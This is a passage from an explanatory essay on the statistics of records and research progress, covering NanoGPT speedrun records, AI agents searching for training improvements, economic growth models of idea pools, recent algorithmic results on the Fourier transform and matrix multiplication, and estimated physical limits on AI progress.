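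The individual sizes add a little information. Among records 22 to 41, the smallest step was 0.2%, the median 1.0% and the largest 3.6%. The mean excess was 1.2 percentage points above a threshold of zero, 1.0 above a threshold of 1% and 0.7 above a threshold of 2%. Extending this decline in a straight line puts the ceiling at about 4.4%. But only five steps were above 2%, far too few to estimate the tail reliably, and a later record soon exceeded that estimate. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported saving 5.6 seconds, a step of roughly 5% at the time, mostly by giving the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring pieces of text.

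A ceiling on records would also be hard to interpret, because many records combine several changes. The 3.6% step, for example, included a new connection in the network, hyperparameter tuning and a more efficient memory layout.

No single distribution describes all the step sizes in the list. Five of the first eleven steps were above 20%, and none of the next 70 was above 11%. The available improvements got smaller as contributors used up the known techniques. Large steps were rare in the later period, but the data don't show whether they were impossible.

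### Does the training time have a floor?

Training a network can't take zero seconds, so the training time must have a floor. As the time approaches that floor, each further 1% reduction should take more work. Suppose the floor is 60 seconds and each hour of work removes a constant fraction of the time above it. Two thirds of the time is removable at 180 seconds but only one third at 90 seconds, so a 1% reduction should take twice as much work at 90 seconds. METR's estimates show no such increase. If the floor is 30 seconds, the work should rise by only 25%, and METR's estimates are too rough to rule that out. The steady amount of work per 1% reduction is therefore some evidence against a floor just below the current record, but not against a much lower one.

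An automated research system built by the company Recursive has since cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes this as closing 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which would put the limit at about 67 seconds. That limit was presumably calculated for a training program close to the current one, and a program that needed less arithmetic would have a lower limit.

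A pause in progress is weak evidence that a record time has reached its floor. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and at least one observer thought the contest had saturated. The time then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes these improvements, most of which came from its author, who had studied language models as a hobby for about six months. So the pause was probably due more to how few people were trying than to a lack of possible improvements.

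### What AI agents found

AI agents can now search for improvements themselves. This makes the draws easier to count, because an agent's failures stay in its logs.

METR gave six AI models the program from record 78, which took about 86 seconds to run. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips for its experiments. METR then re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared because they came from lucky runs. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%.

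These totals combined even smaller improvements. Opus 4.8's best change, a shorter and rebalanced training schedule, gave an improvement of 0.6–0.8%. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which adjusted the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to accept, but rejected some as too closely fitted to the target. METR estimates that people would make more progress than Opus 4.8 on any budget above about $3,300.

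METR started from a recent record because some models remembered older ones. Earlier trials that started from record 12 measured memory as well as research ability. In those trials, a model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search on another track of the contest. This track counts how many times the program updates the network before it reaches the target, and contributors can change only the optimizer (the rule for those updates) and related settings. Two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best human result was 2,990 updates, and Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930, or 2% fewer.

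The agents relied heavily on people's ideas. After their first two rounds of tuning, they had reached about 3,040 updates, but people had meanwhile done better. The agents set the final record only after adopting the new human methods. In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline. The agents also tended to add changes without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Opus 4.7 removed some of them and retuned the rest, it saved about 20 updates.

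The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar search in March 2026 on a different small language model. As Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. About one experiment in 35 succeeded, and the average gain was roughly half a percent. Most of the changes were simple adjustments to existing settings. According to Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, they included changes to the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Any gain from changing the seed is luck.

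### The apple-picking model

If $3,000 spent on an agent buys a 1% improvement, it may seem that $30,000 would buy 10%. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, propose a simple model in which it doesn't. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only a share λ, on the lower branches. Both pick at random from the apples they can reach, so they slow down as fewer are left:

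share of apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast for the same money (λ = 1/2, r_H = 1, r_A = 10).

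| Amount spent | Apples left if all of it goes to the agent | Apples left if all of it goes to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 57% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 25% |

The agent is much better on a small budget, the two are equal at about 0.7, and after that more money for the agent buys almost nothing. The cheapest plan is to use the agent until its next apple costs as much as a person's. This happens at

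x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)],

which is 0.22 in the example. By then the agent has picked eight ninths of the apples it can reach, and all further spending should go to people.

In this model, an agent that stops improving has reached the limit of its own part of the pool, and other searchers may still have plenty to find. A more capable agent has a larger λ, so its release should bring another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown.

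Some of the evidence fits Cunningham and Shetty's model. METR's agents made much of their progress early, and Prime Intellect's agents needed people's ideas to get further. But the newer AI models in METR's test kept gaining slowly even after spending thousands of dollars, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their spending, and did not hit a hard limit within the budget. Prime Intellect's experience also conflicts with the model's assumption of a fixed tree, because each new human method gave the agents more settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

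### Records on other benchmarks

An older study covers many more contests, each in much less detail. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, by Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla, compares 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021, with 1,731 world records for finishing video games as quickly as possible.

They model the size of the t-th improvement as A·t^β, where A and β are constants and β is negative if improvements shrink. For games, the size is the fall in the logarithm of the time. For benchmarks, it is the fall in the log-odds of an error. Replacing the sum of the first T improvements with an integral gives

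total improvement ≈ A·(T^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1).

If β is below −1, T^(β+1) shrinks to zero and the total approaches a finite limit, so the records converge to a floor above zero. If β is between −1 and zero, the total keeps growing, and the time or error rate falls towards zero. (At exactly −1, the total is A·ln T, which also grows without limit.)

For video games, the estimate of β was −0.93, with a 95% interval from −1.01 to −0.86. This is too close to −1 to show whether the records have a positive floor, although they must have one because nobody can finish a game in zero seconds. For the benchmarks, the estimate was −0.57, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.46. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that AI systems were still far from the best possible scores.

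The criterion is unreliable for short series. When Erdil and Sevilla used only the first 10 records of each game, they estimated β at −1.30, with the whole 95% interval below −1, which implied a positive floor. Their estimate from the first 50 records did not imply one. Most of the benchmark series were shorter than 10 records. The longest had 13 improvements, and the average series in the fit had fewer than four.

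The conclusion also depends on the assumption of a power law. Erdil and Sevilla tried a second model, in which each improvement is typically a fixed fraction of the one before. Improvements that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so this model implies a floor. Its forecasts of the last improvement on each benchmark had an average error of 17.3%, against 16.9% for the power law, a difference too small to show which model was right. Level draws from a pool with a ceiling should follow the second model, since each record removes the same share of the gap to the ceiling on average.

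The conclusion that there was a lot of room left for improvement has held up. Since 2021, AI systems have come close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, and researchers have had to keep introducing harder ones. This progress doesn't confirm the power law, because a floor well below the 2021 error rates would have allowed the same progress.

The improvements varied a lot around the trend, and about 2% of the model's predictions were off by more than a factor of seven. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that at most about one in fifty improvements should be ten times larger than recent ones. They assumed that the variation followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. That curve has no upper limit, so the study isn't evidence for or against a ceiling on improvement sizes.

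### The waits between records

Erdil and Sevilla also raise an objection to the basic model of research as draws from a fixed pool. In that model, the number of draws needed for a new record grows about 2.7-fold each time, so if people make attempts at a constant rate, the waits between records should grow just as fast. In both of their data sets, the waits stayed constant or grew only slowly.

This simple model fits the NanoGPT speedrun badly. Under the model, n draws produce only about ln n records, so the speedrun's 82 records would take around 10^35 draws. Nobody counted the speedrun's attempts, but a count exists for Karpathy's agent, which ran 700 experiments. If each experiment had drawn its performance level from a fixed pool, about 7 would have set records. The agent found 20 improvements, far more than luck could explain.

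Jones's growth model avoids the problem by letting the number of attempts grow exponentially. N ingredients can be combined into 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and a steady supply of ingredients produces records at a steady rate. Erdil and Sevilla reply that a model explains very little if modelers can choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts, because it can then fit any series of records. This objection is weaker when the rate can be measured. In the speedrun, however, METR found roughly the same amount of work behind each record, so it seems unlikely that attempts were multiplying by 2.7 from one record to the next.

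Treating each attempt as a draw of a step works better, because a contributor only has to find one change that helps. If one change in 35 helps, the average wait is 35 attempts, however many records came before. The speedrun fits this description after record 19, when step sizes and effort were steady. The video games and the older benchmarks fit less well because their improvements shrank over time, which could happen if the pool of steps slowly gets worse.

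A third possibility is that people do draw whole designs, but from a pool that keeps changing as new methods and tools appear. The long waits follow only if the pool stays fixed.

Erdil and Sevilla also work out which fixed pool would produce their power law. For β = −1, the chance of a time below r must be proportional to exp(−1/r^ν) for small r and some positive ν. This distribution is in the Gumbel domain and has a floor at zero. Its typical gap shrinks as a power of ln n, and so as a power of the number of records. This pool would give improvements of the right sizes, but the waits between them would still grow exponentially.

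### What the records leave out

Lists of records leave out failures. The two contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One tried about 30 ideas over a Christmas break, and a single idea worked, for a gain of 3.1%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes three students who tried a couple of dozen changes before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. Without a count of the failures, nobody can tell whether the chance of success per attempt has changed, even if the successes stay the same size.

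Small successes are missing too. Training is noisy, so a new record that changes how the network learns needs enough runs to show that its average loss meets the target. With eight runs per idea, the students treated any change in loss below about 0.0014 as undetectable. In their tests, cutting 30 updates saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0037, so a change of 0.0014 corresponds to about 0.6 seconds, or 0.8% of the training time. Many useful changes may be smaller than that, so the average step of 1.3% is probably higher than the average for all useful changes. The missing small changes have little effect on estimates of the upper tail, however.

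The estimates of effort are the weakest part of the data. For the six records that contributors discussed with METR, effort ranged from about 4 to more than 50 hours per 1% improvement. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR left out. Including those hours would raise the average from 16 to about 22 hours per 1%. Counting the work of researchers whose papers the contributors used would raise it further. The finding that effort per 1% stayed steady also relies heavily on the language model's estimates. If the number of failed ideas behind each record slowly rose and those estimates didn't reflect it, the true effort per 1% rose too.

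Some speedrun gains may not help larger models. The contest's organisers accept this for certain tricks, such as limiting the size of the network's output scores. Other improvements clearly carry over, such as Muon, which has since helped to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Jordan and colleagues also scaled up the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the original GPT-2 model of that size on a standard test for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's earlier version.

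Small-model records can also understate improvements, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for large jumps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested how much compute various innovations save at different scales. According to METR's summary, the biggest savings came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. A contest with a 124-million-parameter model could record such an innovation as a 1% step, or reject it as a failure. The limit of 8% per step after record 19 therefore applies to one small model, and the same changes could produce much larger steps in frontier training.

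## How large are the jumps that bounded and unbounded distributions produce?

Suppose researchers keep drawing whole designs from one fixed pool. A jump is the amount by which a new record beats the old one. The average size of the next jump equals the mean excess above the current record, so the shape of the distribution's upper tail determines whether the average jump shrinks, stays the same or grows as the record rises.

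### The next jump under three tails

When there is a ceiling, a new record leaves a fraction α/(α + 1) of the gap on average. The average jump is therefore

gap/(α + 1),

which shrinks in proportion to the gap.

With an exponential tail of mean m, the mean excess is the same everywhere, so the average jump is always m.

With a power-law tail, P(draw > x) = x^(−β), the chance that the next record is more than r times the current record R is

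(r·R)^(−β) / R^(−β) = r^(−β).

R cancels, so the ratio of one record to the last always has the same distribution. Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, use this property to estimate β. The ratio averages β/(β − 1), so the average jump is

R/(β − 1), provided that β is above 1.

The jumps therefore grow in proportion to the record. If β is 1 or less, the average jump is infinite because of rare, enormous draws.

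The table shows ten new records, starting from a current record of 1. The three pools are a uniform distribution with a ceiling at 3 (α = 1), an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law with β = 2. The average first jump is 1 in all three.

| New record | Ceiling: average level | Average jump | Exponential: average level | Average jump | Power law: average level | Average jump |
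| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3rd | 2.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 5th | 2.94 | 0.06 | 6 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 10th | 2.998 | 0.002 | 11 | 1 | 1,024 | 512 |

The power-law averages are much higher than typical results. The tenth new record has a median of about 126, but a few histories with huge jumps pull its average up to 1,024.

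Jumps can also shrink when the distribution has no ceiling. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, describes the exponential distribution as the boundary case. If the tail falls off faster than the exponential's, the average jump shrinks from record to record, and if it falls off more slowly, the average jump grows. Redner and Petersen, in *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures*, calculate typical records for the normal distribution. Starting from the mean, the next four are 0.80, 1.37, 1.83 and 2.22 standard deviations above it, so the jumps fall from 0.80 to 0.39. Later jumps are roughly one divided by the current record, in the same units, so they keep shrinking, but their total has no limit.

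Redner and Petersen compared this prediction with 126 years of temperatures in Philadelphia, treating each day of the year as a separate series. The average height of the k-th record rose roughly as √k for the first six records, as expected for a normal distribution. They point out that the normal distribution must stop fitting at some temperature, because physics limits how hot a day can get. The shrinking jumps in their data are no evidence of where that limit is.

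### How much luck matters

With a ceiling, the next jump can't be larger than the gap to the ceiling, which is α + 1 times the average jump. When α = 1, the largest possible jump is therefore twice the average. An exponential tail has no such limit, but only about 1 in 22,000 jumps is at least ten times the average. With a power law of β = 2, the proportion is 1 in 121.

An observer who sees only a list of records doesn't know the average and will probably compare each jump with the one before. This comparison is much less informative, because the previous jump may have been unusually small. The model gives these chances:

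| Tail | Next jump is larger than the last | Next jump is at least ten times the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling, α = 1 | 31% | 4.7% |
| Ceiling, α = 10 | 48% | 8.3% |
| Exponential | 50% | 9.1% |
| Power law, β = 2 | 61% | 15% |

Even as uniform draws approach a ceiling, about one jump in 21 is at least ten times as large as the one before. *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (Miller and Ben-Naim, 2013) shows that, for uniform draws, the chance that every jump has been smaller than the previous one falls as n^(−0.318), where n is the number of draws. This chance roughly halves with each tenfold increase in draws and is about 10% after a thousand. A sudden large improvement after several small ones is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling.

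### When the ceiling is far away

With a ceiling, the next jump can be no larger than the gap between the best result so far and the ceiling, but that gap may be huge. For example, suppose draws follow a power law with β = 1.2 that starts at 1, and a physical limit rules out draws above 1,000. As with the cut-off tail described earlier, the limit hardly matters at first, but it becomes important after about 1,000^1.2, or 4,000, draws.

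After 100 draws, the typical best result is about 45 with the limit and 46 without it. After 1,000 draws it is 262 with the limit and 316 without, and after 4,000 it is 562 and 1,004. After 100,000 draws, the typical best result has stalled at about 970 with the limit but has reached 14,700 without it.

| Current record | Average next jump without the limit | Average next jump with the limit | Largest possible jump with the limit |
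| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 999 |
| 10 | 50 | 26 | 990 |
| 100 | 500 | 136 | 900 |
| 350 | 1,750 | 205 | 650 |
| 900 | 4,500 | 48 | 100 |

The limit lowers the average jump even at the start. When β is only 1.2, much of the average comes from very rare, very large draws, and the limit removes the largest of them. But most jumps hardly change. From a record of 10, the chance that the next record is at least ten times as high is 5.9% with the limit and 6.3% without it.

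With the limit, the average jump grows until the record is about a third of the way to 1,000, then shrinks. Near the limit, the pool behaves like one with α = 1, so the average jump is about half the remaining gap. A search can therefore make tenfold jumps early and later be unable to gain more than 11%, even though the distribution hasn't changed. Someone might conclude from the early jumps alone that there was no ceiling, or from the late ones alone that large jumps had never been possible.

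In machine learning, too, a known ceiling such as 100% accuracy rules out large jumps in accuracy only when the best system is already close to it. If the best system scores 20%, the ceiling still permits a jump to 95%. How likely such a jump is depends on how much of the pool scores that high.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. To apply this measure to the model, we need to know how often records occur. If a field makes the same number of draws every year, then after t years records occur at a rate of about 1/t per year, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. The results below come from this model, and nobody has measured them in real fields.

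The expected rate of progress is the rate of records multiplied by the average jump:

expected progress per year = (1/t) × average jump.

Dividing the average jump by this rate gives t years, because the size of the jump cancels. Fifty years into the search, the average jump equals 50 years of progress at the current expected rate. This holds for a ceiling, an exponential tail or a power law, as long as the average jump is finite.

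AI Impacts also subtracts the time that has passed since the last record. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, note that the date of one record divided by the date of the next is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the dates are late enough. A record broken in year 50 has therefore stood for 25 years on average. The new record is then still 25 years ahead of schedule on average, which is enough for a moderate discontinuity even if the pool has a ceiling.

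In practice, nobody can observe the current expected rate, because it is an average over all the ways the search could have gone. An observer of one field sees long flat stretches and occasional jumps. One rate that the observer can measure is the average since the search began. Measured against that rate, a jump is worth

t × (jump / total progress so far) years,

and now the tail matters.

- **Ceiling:** total progress levels off, while the average jump shrinks as t^(−1/α). The worth of a record therefore changes as t^(1 − 1/α). It falls if α is below 1, stays constant if α = 1, and grows more slowly than t if α is above 1.
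- **Exponential tail:** the average jump is constant and total progress grows as the logarithm of the number of draws, so a record's worth grows roughly as t/log t.
- **Power law:** the best draw grows as t^(1/β) on average, and the average jump is always a fraction 1/β of it. A record is therefore worth about t/β years.

The table assumes 100 draws a year. It measures progress from zero and gives the two bounded pools a ceiling of 1.

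| Tail | Worth of the average record after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling, α = 1 | 0.01 years | 0.01 years | 0.01 years |
| Ceiling, α = 10 | 0.15 years | 0.9 years | 6 years |
| Exponential | 0.19 years | 1.3 years | 10 years |
| Power law, β = 2 | 0.5 years | 5 years | 50 years |

When α = 1, a record adds only about four days of progress at the average rate since the start, because nearly all the progress came early. When α = 10, the figures are close to those for an exponential tail.

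The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on the baseline rate. In the uniform pool, the average new record after 100 years adds as much as 100 years of progress at the current expected rate, but only as much as four days at the average rate since the start.

These results also depend on a constant rate of draws. More generally, the average record's size, measured in years of progress at the current expected rate, is one divided by the number of records per year. If the total number of draws grows by 50% a year, records eventually arrive at about 0.41 a year, so the average record equals about 2.5 years of progress, however old the field is.

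Records in the NanoGPT speedrun came far more often than that. Records 22 to 82 came within about 11 months, so the average one was worth five or six days of progress. None of them improved the time by as much as 8%, so none was worth more than about five weeks. At that pace, a ten-year discontinuity would have to cut the training time by a factor of several thousand in one step, from 81 seconds to a small fraction of a second. The floor presumably rules this out. If the floor were 30 seconds, even a single step to it would be worth only a little over a year. A floor therefore usefully limits discontinuities in this contest, because progress has been fast and the remaining gap is small relative to that pace.

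### Which measurements could separate the cases?

Godrèche and colleagues show that the waits between records have the same joint distribution for independent draws from any continuous distribution, so no statistic that uses only the dates of records can distinguish a distribution with a ceiling from one without. Dates are useful for testing whether the pool and the rate of draws are constant, and the speedruns and benchmarks in the previous section failed that test.

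Counting only the records that beat the previous one by at least a fixed amount can help distinguish between distributions. If uniform draws range from 0 to 1, at most ten records can each add 0.1 or more. With an exponential tail of mean 1, 37% of records beat the previous one by at least 1, however long the search continues. With a power law, the share of records that beat the previous one by any fixed amount rises towards 100%.

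Another option is to count the records that are at least a fixed multiple of the previous one. With a power law of β = 2, a quarter of records are at least double the previous one, at every stage of the search. With exponential draws starting from zero, even an endless search produces only one such record on average.

Counting the records that beat the previous one by at least a fixed amount separates a ceiling from an exponential tail, and counting those that beat it by at least a fixed multiple separates an exponential tail from a power law. Neither count proves that there is a ceiling, because jumps from a normal distribution also eventually become smaller than any fixed amount. Wergen found that rounding makes new records disappear when the distribution is bounded but hardly matters when it has a heavy tail. For example, if a benchmark reports scores in whole percentage points, a field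 near the ceiling may keep improving without setting any new published records.

The main difficulty is a shortage of records. Distinguishing a 31% chance of a larger jump from a 50% chance takes roughly 50 independent comparisons, and a single fixed pool would need more than 10^21 draws to produce that many records. Researchers can combine many short series instead. Redner and Petersen had a series for each day of the year, with 1,707 record highs in total. Miller and Ben-Naim divided the waiting times between about 189,000 earthquakes into short sequences and looked at record lows, which have a floor at zero. The share of sequences in which each improvement was smaller than the last fell as a power of sequence length, with an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.03, close to the 0.318 they had calculated for uniform draws. Machine learning has many benchmarks that researchers could combine this way, but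 they would first have to show that each pool had stayed fixed.

Alcalde and colleagues estimate β from both records and near misses, which are draws within a fixed fraction of the record at the time. With β = 2, an average of three draws land between half the record and the record itself before someone breaks it. If the measurements are precise, including these draws halves the standard error of the estimate. A field that publishes only its records loses this precision. The method assumes a heavy tail, so it can't test whether the tail is heavy.

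When the number of draws is unknown, the number of records can still help identify the kind of tail. With a power-law tail, each record multiplies performance by the same factor on average, so steady exponential growth needs only a steady flow of records. With a thin tail, each record adds a smaller percentage than the last, so steady growth needs a rising flow. Jones used this difference to compare the two tails for the whole economy. Kortum had noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with a power law. But the US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors, and a text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over a century. Economic growth did not speed up to match, so Jones concludes that a thin tail fits better.

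This is fairly weak evidence, since patents come from many fields. A growing number of fields would produce more patents even if every field had a heavy tail. Jones also acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent. A single benchmark with a complete log of attempts would be a cleaner test, if people kept drawing from the same pool.

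## Can the ceiling itself move, and would that be a discontinuity?

The jumps described so far all came from one fixed pool. Over longer periods, people switch to new approaches, each with its own ceiling. Economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades, trying to explain how productivity can keep rising for so long.

### Growth from a fixed pool

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) seeks to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the steps of the argument. Each idea is a way of making one good, and its quality is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. Researchers can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same good, so each patented idea sets a new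 record for quality.

The expected number of patents on a good, as with other records, grows as the logarithm of the number of ideas, whatever the distribution. If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, the total number of ideas eventually grows by 5% a year too, and each good gets a new patent about every 20 years.

Productivity growth does depend on the distribution. A steady flow of patents gives steady growth if each patent's percentage improvement doesn't depend on the current record, and Kortum asks which distributions have this property. If the lowest possible quality is 1, the condition is

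P(draw > x·y) = P(draw > x) · P(draw > y) for all x and y of at least 1.

Only a power law, x^(−β), satisfies this condition. Productivity then grows at 1/β times the growth rate of research. Kortum reports that estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1, so 5% annual growth in research would raise productivity by less than 0.5% a year. With values like these, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth.

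If the distribution has a ceiling, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as n^(−1/α), where n is the number of ideas so far. With 5% growth in research and α = 2, the gap shrinks by about 2.5% a year. When productivity is at 90% of its ceiling, it grows by about 0.28% a year, and at 99% by only 0.025%. Productivity growth approaches zero, but patents still arrive at the same rate as they would without a ceiling, so the slowdown can't be seen in the patent count.

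Growth can continue if new knowledge shifts the distribution. Kortum's 1994 paper mentions this possibility and leaves it to future research. Jones doubts that economists need to assume such shifts. He treats all past and future technologies as one fixed pool. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but he thinks this limits the order of discovery and doesn't require the pool to change.

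Both descriptions can fit the same history. The pool of all physically possible designs has a single ceiling that no discovery moves, but the ceiling on whatever approach people are using at the time does move.

### Why more draws cannot beat a fixed ceiling

Jones proves a theorem that connects the best draw, the number of draws and the tail. Let K be the number of draws so far, and let p be the chance that the next one beats the best of them. Then, for any continuous distribution,

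P(K·p ≥ m) = (1 − m/K)^K → e^(−m).

The first step holds because p is at least m/K only if all K draws fell outside the top m/K of the distribution. So K·p approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the best draw is roughly where the tail probability is 1/K. Jones points out that the theorem also covers bounded distributions such as the uniform. Near a ceiling, p is C·g^α, so the gap again shrinks as K^(−1/α).

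More draws bring the best result closer to the ceiling but can't raise it above the ceiling, even when the number of draws grows exponentially. In Jones's model, for example, N ingredients give 2^N recipes. The table shows the typical best recipe in that model for three kinds of tail.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Ceiling at 1, α = 10 | Exponential with mean 1 | Power law, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
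| 20 | 1 million | 0.75 | 14 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 10^15 | 0.97 | 35 | 34 million |
| 100 | 10^30 | 0.999 | 69 | 10^15 |
| 200 | 10^60 | 0.999999 | 139 | 10^30 |

The ceiling hardly mattered for a field that made a million attempts with α = 10, but with 100 ingredients, the search has practically reached it.

Having no ceiling doesn't guarantee fast growth either. Jones gives the example of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans. It has no upper limit, but its tail is so thin that the best draw rises only linearly even when N grows exponentially.

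A large increase in draws can still bring a field near its ceiling much sooner. Suppose a field has made 1,000 draws a year for ten years from a pool with α = 2, C = 1 and a ceiling of 1. The average gap between its best result and the ceiling is 0.0089. If AI systems then make a million draws in one year, the gap falls to about 0.0009. Those draws would have taken a thousand years at the old pace, but they raise the best result only from about 0.991 to 0.999.

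### A plateau is not a limit

A long period without progress doesn't always mean that research has reached a ceiling, though people often infer one. The Fourier transform is an example. It converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies, and phones and medical scanners use it constantly. Computing it directly from the definition takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

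For six decades, nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly than n log n. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, writes that this rate had seemed the best possible, as it provably is for sorting.

There was even a partial proof. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern studied algorithms that repeatedly take two values, multiply each by a constant and add them. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) summarises the argument. Morgenstern tracked the largest determinant that can be formed from the rows and columns of a matrix describing the calculation so far. Each step can at most double it. The Fourier transform itself has a determinant of n^(n/2), so the number of steps must be at least

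log₂(n^(n/2)) = ½·n·log₂ n.

Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, points out that the doubling rule assumes no constant in the calculation is larger than one in absolute value. Morgenstern had therefore found the limit only for a pool of algorithms that excluded those with larger constants.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, that takes about n·(log n)^(1−ε) steps. Cook gives ε as 10^(−13). For a million samples, this saves about one step in three trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the algorithm broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, though he expects no practical use soon. Cook suggested the next day that the improvement might grow.

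Seven weeks later, on November 24, OpenAI proved that about n·√(log n) steps are enough and that no algorithm of this type can do better, whatever constants it uses. The two bounds match up to arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four to five. The proof doesn't set a limit on running time, because it counts only the weighted sums and real programs spend much of their time moving data.

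In matrix multiplication, the experts had been wrong in the opposite direction and had expected more room for improvement than there was. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, with an algorithm in October and the matching lower bound in November.

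Whether these results were discontinuities depends on how we measure them. In the Fourier case, the exponent on the logarithm had been stuck at 1 since 1965, so the previous rate of progress was zero and any improvement equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate. But for a million samples, the number of steps falls by at most about fivefold, compared with 50,000-fold in 1965. Measuring progress in years is not very informative when a new approach follows a complete standstill.

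### How far away are the physical limits?

If every approach has a ceiling below the physical limit, the distance to that limit is the room new approaches have. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate this distance for AI in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Davidson and colleagues start with software. They estimate that a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and they assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently, so software has at least five orders of magnitude to gain. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searches blindly. For reasons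 like these, they add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The brain is a working example of the first five orders of magnitude, although the comparison between brain operations and chip operations is uncertain. The estimate for the remaining orders is based mostly on judgement.

Chips have a firmer limit. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The present type of chip could deliver only about two of those. But like Morgenstern's proof, Landauer's limit applies to one class of designs. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle exceed it.

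Making more chips could add about five orders of magnitude with solar power on Earth, and nine more with all the energy of the sun. Together, the three sources could add about 24 orders of magnitude without solar power from space and 33 with it.

These numbers limit how large a discontinuity in software efficiency can be. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, a single leap across all 13 orders of magnitude would equal 13 years of progress, only a little above AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. For the leap to equal 100 years of progress, efficiency must have been growing by less than 35% a year. But a sudden ten-trillion-fold gain would transform AI however many years of progress it equaled, so this calculation shouldn't much reassure someone worried about the consequences of a leap.

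### Switching to a new pool

Whether a higher ceiling produces a jump depends on how results from the new approach are spread around the old record. Suppose an old approach has practically reached its ceiling of 100 points, and somebody finds a new approach with a ceiling of 200.

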